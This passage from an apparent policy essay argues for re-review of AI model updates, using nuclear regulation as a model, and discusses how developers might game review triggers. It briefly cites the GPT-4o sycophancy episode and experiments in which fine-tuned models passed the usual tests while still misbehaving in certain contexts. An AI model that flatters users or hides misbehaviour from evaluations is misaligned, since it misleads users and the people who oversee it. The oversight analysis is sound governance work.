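Combining the four approaches looks better than using any one alone. Automatic tests can cover every update, and a plan agreed in advance can cover routine retraining. Experts can then concentrate on the exceptions, while monitoring catches some of the problems the other three miss. Most of the cost is in building good tests, which the developer can reuse for the next update.

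### Volume, urgent fixes and ways around a trigger

The nuclear industry shows that a company can screen many changes. Owners screened about 475 changes and carried out five evaluations per reactor each year. At the same ratio, an AI developer that screened 1,000 updates a year would evaluate about ten.

That ratio is not a target, because the physical changes that owners screened out included San Onofre's redesign. An independent reviewer could check a random sample of the updates that an AI developer screens out. Suppose the developer wrongly screened out ten of its 1,000 updates and the reviewer examined 50 of the screened-out updates. The sample would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one mistake. The reviewer would still have to recognize the mistake, and the NRC's inspectors did not recognize San Onofre's in 2009.

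Requiring re-review could delay urgent fixes. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm from its update. If that change had needed a full re-review first, users would have had the worse version for longer. A sensible exception would let a developer return to a fully reviewed version, or switch off a tool, without waiting.

A new fix deserves more caution because it can hide a problem without solving it. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, further training on good examples produced models that passed the usual tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts. The developer could release such a fix after a short set of tests and complete the re-review within days. The NRC has a comparable procedure for emergencies, but an owner can't use it if they caused the emergency by applying late. A similar condition would discourage AI developers from calling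 ordinary updates urgent.

Developers may also choose designs to avoid triggering a review. Mitsubishi's reasons against some changes that could have lowered the void fraction included difficulty under 10 CFR 50.59. An AI developer might leave out a useful safeguard because adding it would trigger a re-review. It might also split a large update into small ones, stop training just below a compute limit, or use instructions to make a change it would otherwise have made by training.

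Comparing each version with the last fully reviewed one removes most of the benefit of splitting an update to avoid review. Triggers based on a change's effects make it less useful to avoid review by changing the model's instructions instead of training it. A quicker review for changes that only add protection would make developers less tempted to leave them out, but developers would have to show that these changes did not weaken anything else.

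Re-review would be harder to evade if the rule used both a "material change" trigger and a precise numerical one. Caputo accepts that deciding whether a change is "material" necessarily takes judgment, so a company could decide in its own favor. A number is easier for an outsider to check, but the company can aim just below it.

Test-based triggers also give developers a reason to skip tests they might fail. A list of required tests would help if someone outside the product team controlled it and could add to it after each new failure. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process.
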